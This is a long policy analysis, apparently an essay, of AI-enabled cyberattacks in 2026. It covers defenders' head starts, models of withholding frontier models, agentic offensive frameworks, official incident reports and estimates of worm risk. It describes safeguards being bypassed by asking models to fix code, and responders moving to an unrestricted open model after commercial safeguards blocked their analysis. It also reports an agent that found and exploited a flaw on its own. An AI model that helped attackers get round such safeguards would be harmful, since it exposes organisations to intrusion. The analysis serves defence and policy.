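The two positions are compatible, because Chichester was talking mainly about finding flaws and Chismon about acting on them. AI should help both attackers and defenders find flaws, because a search can run on a copy of the software, has a fairly clear measure of success and breaks nothing if it fails. Chismon's objection applies once a defender has to change something that people are using, and the Glasswing backlog shows progress slowing at about that point.

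Chichester also accepted that "we can't patch everything." Some old systems will never get a fix, so their owners have to design networks that limit the damage from one compromised machine, and practise responding to an intrusion. Detection can also help. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the NCSC's finding in March that attacks by the models available at the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Chismon recommended that defenders who want to automate more start with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging each further step by how many systems it touches, how much damage it could do, how critical those systems are, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. The agency is building its own automated defence, Cyber Shield, but Chismon said organisations cannot wait for such systems to protect them.

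The August open letter, which CBS News reported had more than 100 signatories, does not say when its "limited window" for defenders will close. It advises defenders to use cheaper models for broad coverage, keep frontier models for the hardest problems, and find another way to protect a system where a patch would disrupt an essential service. It also proposes to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, which would be much more informative than counting the flaws a model finds. These measures are sensible, even though several signatories sell the AI tools that the letter recommends for hospitals and water companies.

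The fifth premise is therefore true of only some defenders. Mozilla and Microsoft can fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them, or at least much faster than they used to. Volunteer maintainers have fallen further behind, and organisations with old equipment and few staff presumably have too. Attackers can choose their targets, so slow defenders matter more than the average defender.

### A model of withholding

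Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders who are not on the access list. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sets out this trade-off mathematically. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised gangs, can try to steal the withheld model, train another model on its output, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release instead. Ordinary defenders have fewer of these options. Opportunistic attackers mostly depend on a capable model becoming easy to get.

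The main variables are:

- TS and TD: the time until sophisticated adversaries (S) and ordinary defenders (D) have an adequate substitute.
- λS and λD: the yearly rates at which they obtain one, so that the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years.
- TP and μ: the time until the selected defenders have protection in place, and the yearly rate at which they achieve this.
- τ: the time in years from the selected defenders' first access to public release.
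- q: how much the model adds to a group's capability.

The selected defenders gain a head start only if TP is shorter than both TS and τ. Commey assumes that each event is equally likely to happen at any moment, which gives

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, the window lasts a year, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection (μ = 0.5) and adversaries find a substitute in three months on average (λS = 4). The chance of a head start is 11%, and extending the window indefinitely would barely change it because the defenders are so much slower than their adversaries.

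Glasswing's totals allow a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. About 3,000 reported flaws were open on average between May and November, and maintainers patched 532 in a little under half a year, so μ was about 0.4 a year. If adversaries take six months on average to get an equal model (λS = 2) and there is no fixed release date, the chance that the patch comes first is 0.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 17%. If half of the unchecked reports are false, the chance rises to about 24%. It may well be higher for dangerous flaws if maintainers fix those first, but these figures leave out the time users take to install a patch, which would lower it. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, about six times as high, which may be realistic for a company fixing its own code.

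The model also gives the cost of shutting defenders out. If adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do (λS > λD), restriction gives the adversaries more time with the capability. In Commey's baseline they wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Releasing the model would then help defenders more, because fewer of them would have found a substitute already. The capability that release adds for a group after t years is

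q × e^(−λt).

With those baseline rates and equal usefulness (q = 1), after one year release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. For opportunistic attackers with no other way to get a substitute, λ is close to zero, so release adds almost 1. This supports withholding as a defence against opportunistic attackers, who are the main focus of the argument about cheap access, even though it may do little to stop a state.

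Commey also considers a state that already has an equal model. Keeping the model from everyone else no longer weakens that state, but it does weaken defenders. Open release with default safeguards is then better than restriction if

Δb + ΔhD − Δm > ρ × ΔI.

Here ΔhD is the yearly harm that defenders prevent by having the model, Δb is the yearly gain in other benefits, such as privacy and competition, and Δm is the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse. ΔI is the one-off loss from a release that nobody can recall, and the discount rate ρ converts it into a yearly amount. At Commey's rate of 0.35, a one-off loss of 100 counts as 35 a year, so the net yearly gain must exceed 35.

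Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and none was best in all of them. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for selected defenders followed by release in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Widening the range of assumptions raised permanent restriction's share to 32.3%. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute and how often safeguards block legitimate defence.

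In July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse a break-in with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked this legitimate defensive work. The evidence contained real attack commands and exploit code, which the safeguards treated as an attempted attack. The staff had to use GLM-5.2 instead, and running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies.

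The case shows that safeguards can delay a defender in an emergency, though Commey notes nobody has measured how often this happens or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial services and having a vetted model ready to run privately. Commey suggests AI companies could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode, with detailed logs and a later review.

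### Restricting a model or a whole system

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, object that the model is the wrong thing to focus on, because what an attacker can do depends on the model together with the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They cite benchmark results in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of tasks, depending on that software. In their own experiment, a very small model reliably found flaws as part of a larger system but found few or none without the system's hand-built components.

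If they are right, a head start may end before any rival model catches up, because an attacker could get similar results from a weaker model with better software. Defenders can do the same with the models they already have, so being left out of a programme such as Glasswing would also be less of a disadvantage.

The model still matters a great deal, however. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Building good supporting software also takes expertise that novices lack, at least until someone packages the software for them. Riegler and colleagues agree that restriction is necessary but argue that it is insufficient. They want governments to assess complete systems and to make whoever assembles and controls a system responsible for that assessment.

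### When a government cuts off access

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

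Anthropic understood that the order followed a report that the models' safeguards could be bypassed, essentially by asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders make the same request every day. Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them too. Riegler and colleagues see the dispute as a failure of measurement, since there was no agreed way to work out how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do.

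The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its testing centre, CAISI, judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic accepted conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

The order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model worldwide within days, but that defenders lose access too. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without their own frontier developers should negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in the same month.

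## What attackers have done with AI so far

Defenders need a head start only if attackers will use equally good models once they can get them. For most of 2026, there was little public evidence for the fourth premise, that enough people will do so. The evidence became much stronger between September and December, but it consists mainly of official warnings and partial counts.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published early that year, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

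### No visible surge by September

On 22 September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in software fixes, although the conditions for a surge seemed to be in place. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, which gave attackers plenty of newly disclosed flaws to study. Anyone could also download GLM-5.3, which is good at building exploits.

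The security company Orange Cyberdefense, which counts cases of cyber extortion, likewise found no automated attacks run by AI in its figures up to September. These figures are a limited guide, because a ransom note looks much the same however the criminals got in, and because they leave out espionage. Still, the company would probably have noticed if AI had transformed extortion by then.

One likely reason for the delay is that novices could not easily build the supporting software a model needs. Some developers publish this software ready-made. The NCSC calls these packages "agentic offensive frameworks" and says their makers designed them for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. One free framework came out in July 2026. The FBI later said attackers were using it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

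The official picture had hardly changed by 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. Horne was launching the NCSC's annual review, which covers the year to 31 August and so could not have recorded an autumn surge.

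The review also forecast that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and that China and Russia would by then use AI routinely in their cyber operations. The first forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single attack would fulfil it.

### The NCSC's "marked rise"

Three weeks later, on 24 November, three NCSC officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems.

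The officials said attackers had become faster and more persistent, and that the attacks cost little. The attackers were combining frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Cheap models were evidently good enough for many of these attacks.

The attacks involved no new weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". Yet the NCSC also credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". These statements seem to conflict, but the NCSC probably means that a person could have found each weakness, but would not have searched every system a company exposes to the internet and worked through the night. Within minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key that people might have overlooked for years.

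The NCSC added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Many organisations have neglected that practice for years, however, which makes the finding less reassuring about future attacks. The attacks were also noisy, and therefore easy to detect for any organisation monitoring for them, though the NCSC warned that makers of future frameworks may prioritise stealth.

The phrase "a marked rise" gives no figure and refers only to attacks that use AI. Such a rise could occur if attackers changed tools without carrying out more attacks. For example, if attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the share that use AI goes from 2% to 30%, AI-assisted attacks rise fifteenfold, from 20 to 300, with no additional victims. A change of tools might also explain why officials saw no general rise in exploitation in early November but a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks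 three weeks later, although the evidence may just have taken time to reach them.

There are signs that the total number of breaches rose too. According to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), companies that help victims after a break-in told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These companies see only the victims who call them, and AI will not have caused every additional breach. But they counted breaches of all kinds, so the increase cannot be explained just by attackers switching to AI for breaches they would have carried out anyway.

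Other governments described the same development within days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an alert on 1 December, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), after responding to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Like the NCSC, CISA found that attackers were using familiar techniques against familiar flaws, but were reaching more organisations and trying more ways in. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

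Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, in at least two sectors. Italy's cyber security agency saw agents compromise large numbers of systems within hours. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cyber security agency, said "an avalanche" may follow if autonomous attacks become available at bargain prices.

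This agreement is some evidence, but the warnings are not all independent. CISA's alert cites the British, Canadian and FBI notices, and the Canadian agency contributed to the alert. The Swiss and Italian reports add more evidence because they describe attacks in those countries.

### The attack on the European Commission

Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has confirmed that an attack on the Commission's systems "was done with AI tools", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). He said on 19 November that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October after an initial investigation. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reported that the attackers used a publicly available AI tool.

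Regnier also called the attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign". *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) attributes it to an unknown individual or group. The Commission has not said that an AI system started the attack by itself, as "AI-generated" could suggest. It also has not said how much of the work the tool did.

Much of the remaining detail comes from Politico, which broke the story. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as a framework the FBI had warned about a week earlier, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission declined to name the tool.

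The Commission caused some of that disruption itself by taking several applications offline as a precaution. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff "as a whole". That does not rule out a smaller breach, and the Commission did notify affected individuals. It knew of no ransom demand. It would not say who was responsible, how large the attack was or whether it had ended.

The case therefore shows that somebody used AI against a major public institution, with real consequences for its work, but not that the attack depended on AI. The Commission had already disclosed two other incidents in 2026, one in January and one in March, and officials have not linked any of the three. Given that record, it could have suffered another incident in October without AI.

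The Commission also waited four weeks to tell the public. Regnier said, reasonably, that publicity could make defensive measures less effective. But if other victims wait as long, most of November's attacks would still have been secret in early December.

### The FBI's warnings

The FBI issued an alert about one framework on 13 November and a broader notice on 5 December. According to the first, criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the framework against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Greig notes that Canadian officials had handled incidents that moved just as quickly.

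The December notice presents that framework as one example of a "broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks", according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI of any kind "super intelligence" (SI), so the FBI was not saying that attackers have AI far beyond human ability.

The notice says that attackers have run these campaigns since at least October, in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not say which US agencies the attackers had targeted, identify anyone responsible or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The notice also gives no count of incidents, so readers cannot tell whether it describes dozens of serious intrusions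 or thousands of minor ones.

"Largely automated" also means less than some headlines suggest. The frameworks can automate an attack from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise, according to ThreatRoundup's summary. These are therefore cases of misuse, as we would expect from the argument about cheap access.

The warnings came during a run of American breaches and outages, and AI-equipped attackers could easily be blamed for too many of them. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident. Otto reports that recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the non-profit College Board have all been "linked" to the frameworks, which may mean that AI played a large part or only a small one. Greig lists breaches at several more federal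 bodies, including the departments of Defense and Justice, but without evidence that AI was involved in each one.

There is better evidence that the FBI's example has spread. Its code was removed from GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 of the framework's control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The count includes panels belonging to researchers and legitimate testers and misses those that attackers hid, so it does not show how many attackers there are. But it does show that removing the original did not stop people from using copies, which is also a problem with open-weight models.

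### Counts of breaches and exploited flaws

The steepest published increase is in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

An eightfold increase is too large to dismiss, but the regulator was counting reports, which may not match the number of attacks. If criminals break into one company that stores data for many others, each customer may file a report. One large incident could also distort a count that covers only sixteen days. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a count of reports cannot confirm that. The response companies' increase of 30% to 100% is far smaller, so Japan's figure is unlikely to be typical of other countries.

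Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that VulnCheck's count of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady percentage sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is

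flaws recorded × share exploited.

At a share of 1.4%, attackers have used about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. The total for 2025 was less than half as large, so the same share gives fewer than 700. The number of exploited flaws that defenders have to deal with therefore more than doubles, even if the share stays the same.

The steady share is also somewhat surprising. Attackers seem to have exploited the additional flaws at about the same rate as the earlier ones. If AI had mostly been finding obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the number exploited would have stayed at about 700 and the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

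This does not mean that twice as many organisations were attacked, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. This may explain why officials said in early November that exploitation had not risen in line with the number of flaws found, even though VulnCheck's figures imply that it had. The figures also exclude undetected exploitation. Attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn, so the share for 2026 may still rise. The percentage also does not show who exploited a flaw or whether they used AI.

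### Easier ways to commit a crime

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, objects to the fourth premise on the grounds that most criminals have easier methods, such as phishing. Someone who can trick an employee into giving up a password has little reason to learn how to run an AI agent.

The FBI's figures for 2025 indicate that criminals used AI largely to deceive people rather than to break into computers. The bureau's annual report on internet crime had a section on AI for the first time. Rankiteo's *FBI Flags Cybercrime Losses Hit $20.87 Billion As AI Fuels Online Fraud* gives the AI-related total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 70%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime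 stats*.

The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, because victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI. Even if the true losses were five times as high, they would be only about a fifth of the total. The more serious limitation is that the figures come from a year before criminals had the free framework of July 2026 or the open models that came out that summer.

The easiest route can change. For many criminals, phishing has required less skill than exploiting software, but a free framework and a cheap model reduce that advantage. Attackers can also combine the two by getting in with a stolen password and having an agent do the rest, which would help novices most. Hutchins's point therefore explains well why the surge did not come sooner, but it is a weaker reason to expect the surge to fade.

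Motive is a more lasting limit. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, AI will not make many more people want to attack, but each attacker will be able to attempt more. For the fourth premise, that can have the same effect as more attackers. A gang that goes from attacking ten companies a month to forty adds as many attacks as three new gangs attacking ten each.

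Getting paid also remains difficult, and no published figure shows how much the autumn's attackers earned. That difficulty may hold back the growth of crime without doing much to slow espionage. A state that wants a government's files doesn't need a ransom, and many of the victims known so far are public bodies. But Greig reports AI-assisted attacks on banks as well as governments, in dozens of countries, so at least some of the attackers probably want money.

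### Who gains most, novices or experts

The argument about cheap access mainly concerns newcomers, and several officials say newcomers are benefiting. The FBI says the framework in its first alert lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Italy's agency found that frameworks gave less experienced attackers power and reach that traditional hacking rarely achieved.

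Attackers may not need to tell a model how to break in. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw, according to Eric Loui, a CrowdStrike analyst whom Johnson quotes. A novice could have written those instructions, but so could an expert who saw no need for longer ones, and the case doesn't show which.

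Evidence from criminal forums suggests that many novices are still struggling. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors these forums, told Otto that the frameworks are free but that criminals "are still figuring out" how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors and offer to work unpaid to learn. RAND expected setting up an agent to get easier quickly, and these forums are one place to see whether it does.

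Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, sees the largest gains among mid-level attackers. He said that AI lets "mid-tier actors" increase the scale of their operations in ways they otherwise couldn't, and that many criminal groups now have abilities like those of a state, according to ThreatBeat's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation state hackers*. This is plausible, because an established gang already knows how to choose victims and collect money but lacks enough skilled people, and an AI agent can partly make up for that shortage.

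States are using the frameworks too. Greig summarises recent reports from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which both develop AI models and track attackers. Microsoft has evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups are using the framework in the FBI's first alert. Google saw a second framework used in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used the second framework to break into several Asian universities and had allegedly discovered a zero-day in the process.

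If Amazon is right about the zero-day, skilled users are getting something beyond the known weaknesses the NCSC described. But the companies' reports probably overstate skilled users' share of attacks, because large technology companies closely track and name state groups, while a teenager who breaks into a small firm may never appear in a report.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. A novice who goes from no successful attacks to one has improved more, in proportion, than a gang that goes from five a month to nine, but the gang has added more victims. Across a whole group,

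extra attacks = people who try × share who get the tools working × extra successes each.

Suppose 10,000 novices try the tools, 2% get them working, and each of those carries out one successful attack a month. They add 200 attacks a month. If half of 500 skilled groups use the same tools and each manages four more attacks a month, they add 1,000. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, skilled attackers would account for most of the current rise, even though there are far more novices.

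The share of novices who get the tools working could change quickly. Gray is watching for hosted services that would run the frameworks for paying customers, as criminals already do with ransomware. If such a service raised the share from 2% to 20% in this example, the novices' total would rise to 2,000 attacks a month, twice as many as the skilled groups add.

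## What the worst cases would look like

The sixth premise, that the harm could be catastrophic, covers three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Ordinary cybercrime could grow until its total cost was enormous, even if no single attack stood out. One attack could do enormous damage by itself. The third outcome is an overload, in which so many organisations fail at once that there are too few people to repair them.

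### What each outcome requires

A crime wave could be extremely costly without requiring much of any one attacker. It needs many attackers, or a few busy ones, and a supply of poorly defended victims. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. If that rose by half, Britain would lose about £7 billion more each year, roughly the worldwide cost of the most damaging cyberattack on record. But the loss would be spread across thousands of separate incidents, most of which the affected company could handle with its insurer and a repair team.

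For a single cyberattack to cause a disaster, it must exploit a weakness that a great many computers share or hit a victim on which much of the economy depends. The attacker must also be willing to do the damage even though no ransom would make it worthwhile. A gang that gets better at stealing from dental practices has neither the means nor the motive for such an attack, so a rise in ordinary cybercrime is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

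The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how much damage an attack on one important company can do. The company reported about £196 million in direct costs, and the NCSC said the attack was one reason Britain's economy grew only 0.1% that quarter.

An overload happens when attackers break systems faster than responders can restore them. Unconnected attackers could cause one without meaning to, so a crime wave can turn into an overload. The less repair capacity there is, the lower the rate of attacks needed.

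### The worms of 2017

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) presents the fullest public model of a single cyber disaster. Halstead and Righetti both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so its maker does not have to break into each one. Ordinary ransomware, by contrast, takes more work for each extra victim, even if an AI agent does most of it. The model covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and counts only economic losses.

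The precedent dates from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Two states soon used them in worms. North Korea's WannaCry locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded payment. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it infected about 670,000 computers and harmed companies around the world, including some in Russia.

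Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya they draw mainly on Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who found that eight firms hit by the worm lost $1.8 billion and that companies further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The total may be too high, because rivals picked up some of the lost sales and other sales were only delayed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all companies in Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections.

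Damage figures for older worms are much less reliable. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The model's estimate of how much a worm can cost therefore comes from two events.

The older worms are better evidence about motive. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers, some of them apparently just to show off. Then software makers improved their defences. When Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. The dataset behind the model, which runs to 2023, includes only two major worms after 2008, both released by states. The hackers who used to release worms probably still wanted to, but they had lost the ability.

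### Willing but unable, able but unwilling

Halstead and Righetti split the risk into capability, willingness and damage. They sort attackers into five classes. For each class, capability (c) is the chance that a member could produce a destructive worm within a year, and willingness (w) is the chance that at least one member would release it. Then

chance of a major worm = 1 − (1 − c₁w₁) × (1 − c₂w₂) × … × (1 − c₅w₅)

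expected damage = chance of a major worm × damage it does.

The table gives their median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. Capability is the product of the second and third columns, because an attacker needs both a suitable exploit and the skill to do everything else. The last column is the product of all three estimates.

| Attackers, with estimated number | Can build the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Yearly chance of a worm |
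|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (about 1 million) | 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Lone professionals (10,000 to 100,000) | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of about ten (100 to 1,000) | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran (10 to 50) | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states (about 5) | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give about a 4.2% chance of a major worm each year, or one every 24 years on average. If it did $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be about $420 million a year. Nearly all of this risk comes from states, which can make such a worm but seldom want to release one. A million hobbyists would almost certainly include someone willing to release a worm, but hardly any of them could make one. Cheap, capable models would be dangerous because they could enable people who already want to release a worm to make one.

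According to Halstead and Righetti, the main bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit. It lets an attacker remotely take extensive control of a system without any action by the victim, and it works against software on more than 10 million systems. They estimate that developing one costs $100,000 to $10 million, far beyond a lone hacker's budget.

The events of 2017 were an accidental test of whether the exploit is the hard part of making a worm. Two states produced worms within months of the exploits becoming freely available, which suggests that it was. But no lone hacker released a major worm with the same tools. Halstead and Righetti point out that software updates made the tools much less useful after about three months, so amateurs had little time. The rest of the work may also be harder than it looks. If so, a model that supplied only the exploit would add less risk than Halstead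 and Righetti expect, though a model good enough to do that could presumably help with the rest.

### What the experts expected

The researchers then supposed that AI had removed the bottleneck. In their scenario, a study finds that frontier models enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The models have no safeguards and anyone can download them. The expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For comparison, expected damage would rise by $1 billion a year if the annual chance of a $10 billion worm rose by ten percentage points.

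They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the same scenario, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These totals look high beside the historical record. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two best-documented worms, together cost about $11 billion, or roughly $0.4 billion a year over the 26 years from 1998 to 2023. If a respondent expected $20 billion a year after a fivefold rise, they started from $4 billion, about ten times the historical rate. The older worms would raise that rate by an unknown amount, and the world may well be more exposed now than it was then.

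The survey was also small. The first round had 21 respondents, but only six experts answered every question. The second had 17 respondents, including four experts. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Halstead and Righetti present the results as a guide to the order of magnitude, and the survey can't support much more precision than that.

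Opinions differed most on whether skilled groups would release a worm they could not control. For teams of about ten, which include criminal gangs and some terrorist organisations, the researchers put willingness at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. The superforecasters also thought these teams more capable. Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates gives an 11% yearly chance of a worm from such teams alone, compared with the researchers' 0.08%. The historical record supports the lower figure, since no such group is known to have released a worm to cause broad destruction.

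The model may underestimate lone hackers, however, because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable. If abilities vary instead, and a quarter of the 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals had an elite exploit, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If 8% of them could also carry out the other steps, 200 to 2,000 people could release a worm, and only one of them would need to do so. The researchers acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

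The model also assumes that AI does nothing for defenders, but in late October AI helped to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites rely on. In theory, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a web server without a password, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Governments and companies were soon working on urgent updates. If an attacker had made the same discovery, it might have led to a disaster.

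It is unclear whether the scenario has already happened. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. When they wrote, they did not think the condition had been met, because no model in Mythos Preview's class was public without strong safeguards, but they could not rule out that an open-weight model would meet it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, has since come close to being that model. However, those tests did not measure whether a model meets the condition, and the browser exploits in many other tests don't count as elite because they only work if somebody visits a website.

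Most respondents thought safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk, but they disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was enough. Project Glasswing's partners had about that long before an open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### A worst case of about $100 billion

The $100 billion figure is also based on two attacks from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Both did less harm than they might have, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. Because they scaled up real attacks rather than modelling a future one, the estimate reflects the computers of 2017. They note that better security may have lowered the risk since then.

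A $100 billion worm with a 1% chance of occurring each year would add $1 billion to expected annual losses, as much as a $10 billion worm with a 10% chance. The survey question covered all attacks costing $10 billion or more, so the results don't show how likely a $100 billion worm is.

Whether such losses count as catastrophic depends on the definition. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Both worms of 2017 caused losses roughly at or above California's threshold but far below OpenAI's, so by California's definition, catastrophic cyberattacks have already happened without AI.

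Other developers mostly avoid giving a figure. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, compares their definitions. Amazon's threshold is a model that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Google DeepMind refers to additional harm "at severe scale". Meta lists outcomes, including the automated takeover of a well-protected company network and widespread economic damage from scams. Under Meta's definition, many scams can therefore add up to severe harm even if no single one is severe.

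### Attacks on physical equipment

The worm model leaves out physical damage, which Halstead and Righetti consider very hard to cause. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm the United States and Israel used to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. It took years of specialist work and may have delayed Iran's enrichment by several months. The software alone cost millions to tens of millions of dollars. The head of the CIA at the time put the cost of the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including human spying and mock centrifuges for testing.

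Programming was evidently a small part of that cost. A model can learn to operate unfamiliar industrial equipment, as happened in Booz Allen's laboratory and in Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial attack, but it cannot recruit an informant inside a plant or build a copy of the machinery. AI therefore reduces the cost of the code much more than it reduces the difficulty of causing precise, lasting damage.

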